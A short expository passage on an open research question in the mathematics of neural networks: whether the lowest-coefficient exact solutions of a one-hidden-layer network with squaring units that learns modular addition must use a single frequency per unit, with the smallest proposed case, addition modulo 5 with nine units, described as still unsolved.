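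Researchers also don't know whether the lowest coefficient always corresponds to an algorithm that people can recognize. Levine asks this about a network that learns modular addition with one hidden layer of units that square their inputs. In some exact solutions, each active unit uses a single frequency, much like the trigonometric algorithm in trained transformers. Levine asks whether all the exact solutions with the lowest coefficient in a region around one of these must also have this single-frequency form. Even the smallest case Levine proposes, addition modulo 5 with nine hidden units, was unsolved in September 2026.
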